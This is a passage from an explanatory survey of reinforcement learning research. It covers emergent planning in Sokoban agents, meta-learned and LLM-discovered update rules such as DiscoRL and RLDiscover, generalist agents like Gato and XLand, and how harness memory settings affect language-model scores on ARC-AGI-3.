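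Search mattered more during training. When MuZero's search-based training was replaced with R2D2's model-free method on Ms. Pac-Man, using the same network, the agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score, about the same as R2D2's. MuZero still learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of possible actions in that game, though more simulations produced much better results. These experiments cover only one game, but they suggest that on Atari, search mostly serves to produce good training targets for the policy network.

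In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2020) varied when and how deeply MuZero plans. In most of their environments, search was most useful for creating training targets and collecting more informative experience. Simple, shallow planning often worked as well as deeper planning. They suggest that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning, in which case they can't be used to measure how useful planning is.

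They also tested whether planning helps an agent in situations it hasn't trained on, where we would expect a model to be useful. Planning helped only slightly, and only when the model was highly accurate. An agent can play well without such a model, as the title of *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) indicates. These findings weaken the hope that a world model learned in one setting will let an agent adapt immediately to another, as people do when they change their goal in Frostbite.

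DreamerV3 provides further evidence that much of a world model's value comes from how it helps the agent learn during training. Hafner and colleagues trained its internal representations either only to reconstruct observations or only to predict rewards and values, and found that most of the performance depended on reconstruction. Work on MR.Q led to a similar conclusion. Predicting the future can help an agent learn which information matters, with or without a planner.

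### Planning that nobody programmed

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) tests whether an agent can develop its own planner. Guez and colleagues built a network with no search procedure or separate world model and trained it with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, leaving it to learn to plan if planning was useful.

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, is a stack of ConvLSTMs, which are recurrent networks whose memory is laid out like a picture, so that each part of the memory corresponds to a part of the screen. The DRC runs the whole stack several times before choosing each action. A common version has three layers and runs them three times, which gives it nine layers of computation per move.

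Researchers often test planning on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. This makes looking ahead much more important than in most Atari games.

The DRC behaves as if it plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) reports that it outperforms agents with a built-in planner, including MuZero, on Sokoban, and that it solves more levels when given extra time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured the benefit of extra time throughout training by comparing a network given eight extra steps of computation with one given none. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps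 because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent plans, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore examined the internal activity of a DRC trained on 250 million steps of Sokoban. They used *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from that activity. For example, a probe might be trained to predict the direction in which the agent will later push a box off a given square. If it succeeds well before the push, the network already contains information about the agent's future moves.

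Such information could still be a by-product with no effect on the agent's actions. The researchers therefore also changed the internal activity to represent a different plan, and found that this could change the agent's behaviour to match. This is much better evidence than the behavioural tests that Clune cited, because it connects a plan inside the network with the actions that follow. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in another DRC in more detail, identifying parts of the network's memory that hold paths across the level and learned filters that extend those paths.

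These studies are evidence against Marcus's claim, based on AlphaZero's tree search, that designers must build in planning. But the evidence comes from one type of network and one puzzle, Sokoban, which suits the design very well. The whole level is visible, and the network's memory has a place for every square, so the network can lay out a route as if on a map. Guez and colleagues chose this memory layout and the repeated computation that a search could use, though they did not program a search. The layout would help less in a first-person game, where the squares of the picture don't correspond to fixed places in the world.

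## Whether learning algorithms can be discovered instead of designed

The DRC developed its own way of planning, but people wrote the algorithm that trained it. DQN, Agent57 and DreamerV3 also depend on a human-designed *update rule*, the procedure that turns experience into changes to a network's weights. Clune wanted programs to learn this procedure too. Researchers first had programs learn a single number in the rule, then replaced most of the rule with a neural network. More recently, they have had language models rewrite it as code.

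### Learning one setting

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, started with the discount factor. Their method has two loops. The inner loop is ordinary training, which updates the agent's weights using the current discount factor. The outer loop tests the updated agent on fresh experience and adjusts the discount factor so that later updates work better. It does this by the chain rule:

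$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \gamma} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the update and $J'$ for the agent's error on the fresh experience. The result is called a *meta-gradient*.

For example, an agent might have only one weight, its estimate of a situation's value. The estimate is 4, the discount factor is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation that it values at 10. The inner loop's target is $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.2. Raising the discount factor by 0.01 would have raised the new estimate by 0.01, so $d\theta'/d\gamma$ is 1.

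Now suppose fresh experience gives a return of 9 from the same situation. The squared error is $(9 - 4.2)^2$, and its slope with respect to the estimate is $-9.6$. The meta-gradient is therefore $-9.6 \times 1$, so a higher discount factor would have reduced the error. With an outer learning rate of 0.01, the discount factor rises to about 0.6. If the return had been 3, the discount factor would have fallen slightly.

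Agent57's bandit also adapts the discount factor, but only between episodes, and it chooses from 32 hand-picked pairs of settings. A meta-gradient can reach any value and uses the same experience as ordinary training, but it moves in small steps and works only for settings whose effect on the update can be differentiated. The bandit can jump straight from a short horizon to a long one, and it selects settings by the game score they produce.

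The version that Xu and colleagues ran on Atari also accounts for only a setting's immediate effect on the latest update, so it can miss benefits that take thousands of updates to appear. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most such methods account for effects only one update ahead, although looking several ahead can work better.

Xu and colleagues added meta-gradients to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent with many actors playing at once, and trained it for 200 million frames on each of the 57 Atari games. The outer loop needs a discount factor of its own to measure returns on the fresh experience, and the researchers set this reference value by hand. These are the median human-normalised scores:

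| | Fixed or reference value 0.99 | Fixed or reference value 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount factor | 192% | 257% |
| Learned discount factor | 281% | 276% |

Raising the fixed discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 by hand increased the median by 65 points. Learning it instead added only another 18. But the learned version did about as well with either reference value, so it could largely replace manual tuning. The reference value mattered more when games started from positions in human play, where the medians were 233% and 268%.

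To learn the discount factor, Xu and colleagues also had to give the network the current discount factor as an input, because the meaning of the network's learned values changes with it. Without that input, the median score in the human-start test fell from 268% to 183%, below the 212% of ordinary IMPALA.

### Learning the whole rule

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) used a neural network to produce the target for each update and trained that network while the agent was learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) went further and looked for one rule that could train new agents in many environments. The resulting rule is called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

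An actor-critic update rule has to settle two things: how much more or less likely to make the action just taken, and what the agent should learn to predict. In A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, the agent predicts future reward and makes an action more likely if the result was better than predicted. LPG replaces both formulas with a recurrent network. The agent outputs a policy and a list of 30 numbers, $y$, to which nobody assigns a meaning. LPG then updates the agent in the direction

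$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)$$

LPG supplies $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{y}$. The action becomes more likely if $\hat{\pi}$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves the agent's 30 numbers toward the target $\hat{y}$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. LPG works backward through a stretch of play, so its output for an action can depend on what happened afterwards. Its inputs are the rewards, the discount factor, the probability of the action taken and the agent's predictions. They don't include the screen or which action was taken, so the same rule can train agents that have different images and controls.

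To discover the rule, the researchers trained many agents from scratch, each in its own environment, using the same LPG network. After every few updates, the program calculated how a small change to LPG would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusted LPG accordingly. Ideally, these adjustments would be based on how well an agent plays at the end of its training. That would require backpropagation through the agent's entire learning process, and *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) notes that memory limits this. Oh and colleagues instead backpropagated through a shorter window of the learning process.

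The discovery environments were 15 toy problems, mostly small grids where the agent collects objects. LPG outperformed A2C on most of them. The researchers could recover the ordinary value function from the 30 numbers almost as well as from a standard method, along with values for shorter horizons. So LPG had learned its own version of a value function, which people usually build in. A variant given a conventional value function did much worse, which suggests that learning this part helped on these problems.

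LPG then trained agents on Atari games, none of which had been used to discover it. It beat the human baseline on 14 games but performed worse than A2C overall. LPG was a poor practical algorithm, but its results were evidence that a rule learned on toy grids could carry over to very different tasks. The number of games on which it beat the human baseline also grew as the researchers added more toy environments, especially a simple problem in which the first action determines a reward at the end.

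Oh and colleagues still gave the discovery process a lot of help. They added four terms to keep it stable and used a bandit to choose the agents' learning rates while it ran. On new environments, people had to choose the learning rates by hand, as they would for any other algorithm.

### DiscoRL: a rule discovered on Atari

Five years later, a DeepMind team with several of the same members published a much stronger result in the *Nature* paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. The project's page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes the method, DiscoRL. Its update rule is a *meta-network*, which defines what the agent's policy and predictions should move toward after each stretch of play. The meta-network starts with random weights. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own environment, and the program averages the changes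 to the meta-network calculated from their results. The framework can handle hundreds of agents in parallel.

According to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), the agent in the released version produces a policy, a conventional value estimate, the outputs of an action-conditioned model, and 600 numbers with no preset meaning. The meta-network contains one recurrent network that processes stretches of play and another whose memory carries over from one update to the next. The second network's memory lets the rule behave differently at different stages of an agent's training.

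DiscoRL leaves less to discovery than LPG in one respect, because its designers built in the value function that had to be discovered in LPG. They also kept R2D2's formula for compressing large values. Oh and colleagues found that the 600 numbers with no assigned meaning carry other information about important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices will be.

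*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) describes a first discovered rule, Disco57, which was found using the 57 Atari games. An agent trained with it reaches an interquartile mean human-normalised score of 13.86, or 1,386%, which is higher than earlier hand-designed rules, including MuZero's, had reached.

This score is impressive but weak evidence of generality. The outer loop improved Disco57 on the same 57 games used to measure the score, which is an automated form of the tuning that Machado and colleagues criticised. The interquartile mean also leaves out the worst quarter of the results, so the figure can't be compared with Agent57's 57 wins.

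The results on other benchmarks matter more. Oh and colleagues froze Disco57 and used it to train new agents on ProcGen (games with randomised levels) and DMLab-30 (tasks in 3D environments). They then discovered a second rule, Disco103, using ProcGen and DMLab-30 as well as the Atari games. They tested both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game displayed in text) and Sokoban, none of which had been used to discover either rule. They report that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing methods across the benchmarks. DiscoRL also worked for agents with far more weights and training data than those used to discover it.

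Disco57 therefore did well on the kind of test that Agent57's critics wanted, though it is a general algorithm and not a general network.

Performance also improved as the researchers used more experience and a larger number of varied and complex environments. Luo reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, equivalent to about 14 years on a single core. DeepMind has released the finished rule, so other researchers can use it without repeating that computation.

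### An outside examination

Luo ran the released Disco103 mostly on very small games, where it is easier to see what the rule does. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from a thousandth to a thousand, and agents trained with Disco103 played well across the whole range. When Luo erased the rule's long-term memory after every update, the agents played well only with factors of 1 or more. The rule had evidently learned to use this memory to compensate for very small rewards, a problem that designers usually handle with a formula.

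Luo also reversed the effect of the controls halfway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN, but DQN was replaying up to 100,000 old experiences, many from before the change. With a replay buffer matched to Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly better, so the earlier gap was largely due to how much old data each agent kept, not to a better learning rule.

Disco103 also showed little advantage at finding rare rewards. In DeepSea, a test where each extra row roughly halves the chance of finding the reward by random moves, it solved 12 of 15 runs at a depth of 12 rows. A2C and DQN each solved 11, and none of the three was reliable at greater depths. This may be because the outer loop improves a rule by comparing rewards, so if no agent in the population ever finds a reward, the meta-gradient provides no signal for improving the rule. R2D2 had the same difficulty on Pitfall!,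 though it was learning to play a game rather than learning a learning rule.

Luo's 30 runs of Pong on full Atari all stayed near the lowest possible score. After a million interactions, the first layer of the agent's network output only zeros for a set of test screens, which suggests a fault in the network or the training set-up. The failure doesn't refute DeepMind's result, but this single-author preprint doesn't independently confirm the Atari score either.

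### Has the handcrafting moved up a level?

People still decided a great deal in DiscoRL. They chose the environments and the outer objective, which is to increase the agents' rewards. They designed the meta-network and the optimisation method that trains it, and decided that agents should output 600 numbers with no preset meaning alongside a policy and a value. A critic could say, as Brooks did of image recognition, that designers have only moved from writing update rules to writing the systems that produce them. Oh and colleagues suggested in 2020 that research could make a similar shift, from developing algorithms by hand to building a proper set of environments.

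The reply is that the new handmade layer needs less work from researchers. They had to diagnose NGU's failure on Surround and invent a second value network to improve on it, but they could improve on Disco57 by adding environments and computation to much the same discovery process. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods that scale with data and compute may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in future. This fits Sutton's advice to build in methods for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

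The reply is persuasive about the update rule, but people can still put knowledge in through their choice of environments. The delayed-reward problem helped LPG because its designers already knew that delayed rewards cause trouble. A rule discovered on Atari may also depend on assumptions that suit Atari, as reward clipping did, and these would be harder to notice in a network's weights than in a line of code. The tests on NetHack and Crafter reduce this worry but don't remove it, because people designed those games to be playable and rewarding too.

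Some researchers are also trying to automate the design of environments. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) extends LPG with an automated search for useful training environments. In *DiscoGen*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program to generate whole algorithm-discovery tasks, including several kinds of reinforcement learning. Someone still has to write the generator, so some handcrafting always remains, but it matters less if each handmade layer serves many more tasks than the one it replaced.

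### Algorithms written by language models

A language model can propose a new algorithm as ordinary code, and a program can test it by training an agent. The search keeps the versions that score well and prompts the model for further changes. Unlike meta-gradient methods, it needs no derivatives, and it produces code that people can read. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote that comparisons between approaches were severely lacking, and compared several, including learned networks and code from language models.

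Work of this kind grew quickly in 2026. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolves update rules as executable code while keeping the agent's network, optimiser and training loop fixed. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information. One of these, VAD-CFR, is a new variant of an established method.

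*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite up to five components of an existing algorithm, such as how it estimates values or explores. The model first changes one component at a time, chosen by a bandit algorithm, and can later change several together. Fully testing 230 candidates would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, so the program gives each a short trial and fully trains only the five best, which reduces the total to about 87 GPU-hours.

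The researchers applied this to DQN, PPO and SAC, an algorithm for continuous control, on simulated robots, driving and a few simple classic problems. The rewritten algorithm scored higher in all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. Much of this came from weak starting points. When the search began instead from strong public versions of SAC, it improved on all nine tasks, but the median gain was only 2.6%. The table shows average scores on four of those tasks:

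| Task | Researchers' own SAC | After search | Public SAC | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Cheetah-run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,429 | 4,672 | 4,690 |

On HalfCheetah, the search nearly doubled the score of the researchers' own version but still scored below public, human-written code. The same happened on four of the nine tasks.

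Chance also plays a part, because the reported program is the best of five finalists on three training runs each. Suppose the five finalists and the original were all equally good and differed only by luck. The best finalist would beat the original five times out of six, and would do so on all nine tasks with a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^9 \approx 0.19$$

The probability of 26 improvements out of 26 by chance is below 1%, so the broader set of improvements is hard to dismiss as luck. The nine wins over strong code are less convincing because they are mostly small, although three were gains of 20% or more, including the one on Ant. The largest gains are the least stable. On a robot task called pick-place, a reported 141-fold improvement comes from averaging three runs that scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

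Across tasks, 21 of the 22 best programs discovered for SAC and PPO use an error measure that limits the influence of extreme mistakes when the agent learns values. Human designers know the problem of extreme numbers well, and have dealt with it through reward clipping, PopArt and DreamerV3's symlog. The search may have repeatedly addressed this problem partly because language models learn from what those designers have written. DiscoRL's meta-network starts from random weights, so it doesn't learn from their writing.

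DeepMind looked for one rule that would work in every environment, while Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each task. They found that some of the resulting programs transfer to new tasks, but a collection of algorithms that a machine has specialised for different tasks is closer to what Irpan recommended than to one general learner. Li and colleagues' approach does make failures easier to diagnose. The first search on Ant gained only 1.4%, and the researchers saw in the code that three components hadn't changed. They concluded that the search had explored too little and restarted it from the public version. The resulting 27% gain therefore depended on a person reading the program and choosing a better starting point.

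## What later agents show, from single networks for many tasks to language-model agents

Writing a separate program for each task can raise scores, but each agent still has to learn its task from scratch. In 2022, groups at DeepMind and Google Research each trained a general network instead. Unlike Agent57 and MuZero, each of these networks used one set of weights for many tasks.

### Gato: 604 tasks in one network

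*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind agent that plays Atari games, captions images, holds simple conversations and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Gato is a *transformer*, the type of network behind large language models, and learns to predict the next item in a sequence. It has no planner, novelty reward or controller.

Gato converts all its observations and actions into one sequence of items called tokens. Text becomes numbers below 32,000, button presses become numbers below 1,024, and an image becomes a sequence of small square patches. A motor command between −1 and 1 falls into one of 1,024 equal steps, numbered from 32,000 upward. A command of 0.5 falls into step 768, so it becomes token 32,768.

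Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

where $s_l$ is a token and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave it. The switch $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for things the agent observed. Suppose a recorded agent pressed "left". If Gato gave "left" a probability of 0.8, the loss for that token is about 0.22, and if it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Gato therefore learns to do whatever the recorded agent did. The formula contains no reward.

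For the simulated tasks, the recordings came from specialist reinforcement learning agents, each trained on its own environment. The researchers kept only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. So ordinary deep RL had to solve each of these tasks before Gato could learn it.

Gato got at least halfway from random play to the specialist's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it on 44 of 51 games. The specialists it copied were also below the human average on the other seven. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 44 to 23 to sharing weights with other tasks. Reed and colleagues expected a larger network to do better, but they kept Gato to about 1.2 billion weights so it could control a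 robot in real time.

The researchers also tested whether this broad training helped Gato learn new tasks. They withheld four tasks, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the remaining data worked best for balancing a pole and for a robot assembly task. It did not help on the Atari game Boxing, where a network that started from random weights seemed to do better. The researchers suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) also judged that Gato did not fully benefit from its shared framework.

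Results were better on the robot arm, where shared training helped a great deal with a new task that closely resembled an old one. Gato's original stacking data all showed a red block going onto a blue one. After further training that included 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch.

### Multi-Game Decision Transformers

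In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) present a network with 200 million weights that plays 41 Atari games. It learned from records of DQN agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert. They found a way to do better than imitation alone, which should produce play about as good as the data.

A *decision transformer* learns which actions go with which future scores. At each step it reads the screen, the total reward still to come (the return), the action and the immediate reward. After training, it can be asked for the actions that go with a high return. In the original version, a person specifies that target, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains. Lee and colleagues had the network predict the likely returns itself, then shifted the odds toward the higher ones by giving each return $R$ a weight of

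$$P(R)\,\exp\left(10\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

Here $P(R)$ is the probability that the network gives to $R$. With the new weights, the program usually picks a high return, but rarely one to which the network gives a very low probability. If returns range from −20 to 100, and the network gives a return of 20 a probability of about 0.9, 80 about 0.1 and 100 only 0.0001, the program picks 80 about 94% of the time and 100 less than 1% of the time.

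The decision transformer's interquartile mean score was 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for the data it learned from. Agents trained on a single game still did better. When the researchers trained one network on all the games by ordinary reinforcement learning, its median score was only 68%. They suggest that such a network has to explore and generalise across games at the same time, while the decision transformer only has to learn from experience that other agents have already gathered. The reinforcement learning network also learned from its own predictions, which may have made training less stable.

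The 126% is an interquartile mean, so like DiscoRL's score it can't be compared with Agent57's 57 wins. The researchers also chose only games on which DQN had clearly beaten random play, so each game had recorded successes to imitate. The agent therefore didn't have to find those successes itself, which is the problem Agent57's novelty rewards were meant to solve.

Lee and colleagues trained the network further on five games it had not seen, using 1% of each game's data. Every network already trained on the 41 games beat one trained from scratch on the same small sample. Training on many Atari games therefore helped with new ones, at least when the network could learn from another player's games.

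### XLand and AdA: practice on endless tasks

XLand shows what reinforcement learning can do without recordings, if the tasks are varied enough. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand as a space of 3D worlds in which a program can generate a vast number of games. Each game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as being near, seeing or holding something. The reward is

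$$r = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else to see the opponent. A player who holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one gets 0 for the first option. If the opponent is in view, the second option gives 1, so the reward is 1.

The agent receives a first-person view and its goal as inputs, but not its reward, so it has to judge for itself whether it has reached the goal. After training on 700,000 games, it scored some reward on every withheld test level that people could solve. It could also play Capture the Flag without further training, though it had never encountered the game.

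This is success on unseen tasks, the most demanding meaning of "general". However, scoring some reward is an easy standard to meet, and the researchers describe the agent's behaviour as widely useful rather than optimal. In some games it tried things until it recognised that it had reached its goal. The unfamiliar games also used the same controls, physics and vocabulary of goals as the training games.

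The agent needed considerable design work to get this far. Its network includes a goal-attention module that helps it relate what it sees to its goal. A program adjusted the training tasks to the agent's performance, several agents trained at once, and each generation began by learning from the previous one. Stooke and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a fixed range of tasks did not succeed. Every component helped, and changing the tasks during training was particularly important. That supports Clune's emphasis on generating environments, though people still wrote the generator and chose what the goals could contain.

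AdA, a later agent, had several attempts at each new task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared it with people on 30 handwritten tasks that were not used in training. AdA's median score rose with practice about as steeply as the humans'. More attempts improved its score on over 80% of the tasks. Researchers still specified its memory, pool of training tasks, curriculum and teacher.

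### Starting from a pretrained model

DeepMind continued this line with SIMA 2, which Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) present as a generalist agent for virtual worlds. The team includes Volodymyr Mnih, who led the work on DQN, and Clune.

By then, many researchers had stopped training such agents from random weights. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes GEA, which starts as a pretrained model for text and images and is then trained on recordings of robots, games and computer interfaces, and with reinforcement learning. On a simulated task of picking up objects in unfamiliar rooms, GEA succeeded 83% of the time and beat a reinforcement learning agent that had access to the simulator's exact state. Across its benchmarks, it beat or came close to specialist systems.

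The handcrafted parts of these agents are often the interface and the reward. *OmniActor* (2025) notes that GEA uses a special tokeniser to handle the actions of different machines. It also describes NaviMaster, an agent for both screens and physical spaces, whose designers included distance in its reward. This assumes that getting closer usually means making progress, which can easily be false in a maze.

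Google DeepMind has also moved general models into factories. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. This is impressive practical evidence, but we can't tell from the success rate on one job how much the engineers built in for it.

### What a harness adds

A large language model can't play a game by itself, because it only receives input and produces output. The software around it, called a *harness*, converts the game into input the model can read. At each turn, the harness sends the current screen, the available actions and some record of what has happened. The model reasons and outputs an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the next request.

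The model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays, so if it finds that a red switch opens a door, it will have to find this out again unless the record includes it. A model can read only a limited amount at once (its context window), so the harness has to drop or summarise older parts of the record. The harness may also supply tools, such as a place to write and run code.

Some harnesses contain much more knowledge of the task than others. A harness for a Pokémon game, for instance, could read the player's position from the game's memory, draw a map or plan a route to the next town. These aids would be as game-specific as a Pitfall! object detector. A notebook that the model can fill with anything is closer to DQN's replay buffer, since it would be just as useful in another game.

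According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model finished Pokémon FireRed with a "vision-only" harness, which gave it only images of the game and no text description of the game's state. That term doesn't specify how the harness stored the model's notes. The model's training data may also have included a good deal about the game, because people have been writing guides to FireRed since 2004.

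Slay the Spire 2, a card game, is a better test of play without such guides because it was released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which the model beat a randomised daily challenge using Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. The training data could still have covered the first Slay the Spire.

### Switching memory on and off

ARC-AGI-3 removes more of this advantage. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses compared with people.

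GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, which puzzled OpenAI. Its researchers found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began discarding the oldest part.

OpenAI's version instead kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and used *compaction*, which summarises a long history rather than discarding old material. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

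This is close to a controlled test of memory, since the model and the games stayed the same. But OpenAI ran it on its own model and reports only the combined effect of the two settings. The unit for the harness's limit also changed from characters to tokens, though OpenAI considers that difference small.

The result also raised the question of what counts as unfair help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that the provider offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. His distinction is much like the one between knowledge of a particular Atari game and a mechanism meant for any game.

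### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter* keeps the model's own reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games, which are not open to the public:

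| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same effort, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low. The effort setting mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to work out so much again at each step, but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the Provider Adapter runs used about half as many tokens. Overall, the Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, by about a third at maximum effort and by more than half at high.

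So Astra's score depended heavily on a part outside its network. Like R2D2's gains from added memory, this supports the view that capable agents need more than one undivided network. But the Provider Adapter contains no puzzle solutions and no list of things to look for. People designed how it stores the information that the model produced. Agent57's episodic memory divides the work in the same way, but it stores screens to measure novelty, while the Provider Adapter stores reasoning to guide play.

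The gap is a poor measure of how much a modular design helps in general. Both runs used a harness with some memory, so neither tests an undivided network. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. Resetting R2D2's recurrent memory at every step would presumably lower its scores too, but that wouldn't show how well a network trained without that memory could play.

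A better model also made up for much of what the harness lacked. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises people for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This 55-point gain required no new part in the harness and was larger than the 36 points the Provider Adapter added to Astra at maximum effort. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness alone.

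### Modules that the model writes

With more tools, Astra built some of its own parts. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

EMPA also planned with a model it had written, but its designers had decided what that model could contain, whereas Astra chose what to represent and how. Astra's approach resembles the modular agent that Clune thought an automated process might produce. But a person still supplied the place to run code, and the language model had learned programming in its earlier training.

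Other teams specify more of the structure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists harnesses for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, mostly with scores that the teams report themselves:

| Harness | What its designers specified | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho | A conversation for each game, and a builder that can write and test a model of the game | 100.0% |
| Retrodict | Proposed rules must explain the recorded past before the agent acts on them | 99.9% |
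| OPINE-World | One agent acts while another rewrites and tests a model of the game | 78.4% |
| DreamTeam | Six fixed roles that share files and a model of the game | 38.1% |
| OpenClaw | A general harness with memory and code tools | 5.2% |

We can't use the table to rank the designs, because the leaderboard doesn't list which language model each team used. It does show that having many parts doesn't guarantee a high score. DreamTeam's run cost $18,000 and scored 38.1%, while Retrodict's cost $654 and scored nearly 100%. ARC Prize itself entered a "Human Intelligence Harness", which had as much human intelligence built in as possible and scored 95.3%. A high score on the public games is therefore weak evidence of general ability unless we know how much the agent's designers already understood about the games.

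NVIDIA has better evidence that a harness can be general. Its AVO system adds a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent stops making progress. Engineers first used AVO to speed up programs for graphics processors, and it tried more than 500 approaches over seven days. They then connected the same agent to ARC-AGI-3 through a new interface, and it completed all 183 public levels using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. So a handmade architecture carried over to a very different kind of work, which critics of Agent57 had doubted its parts would do.

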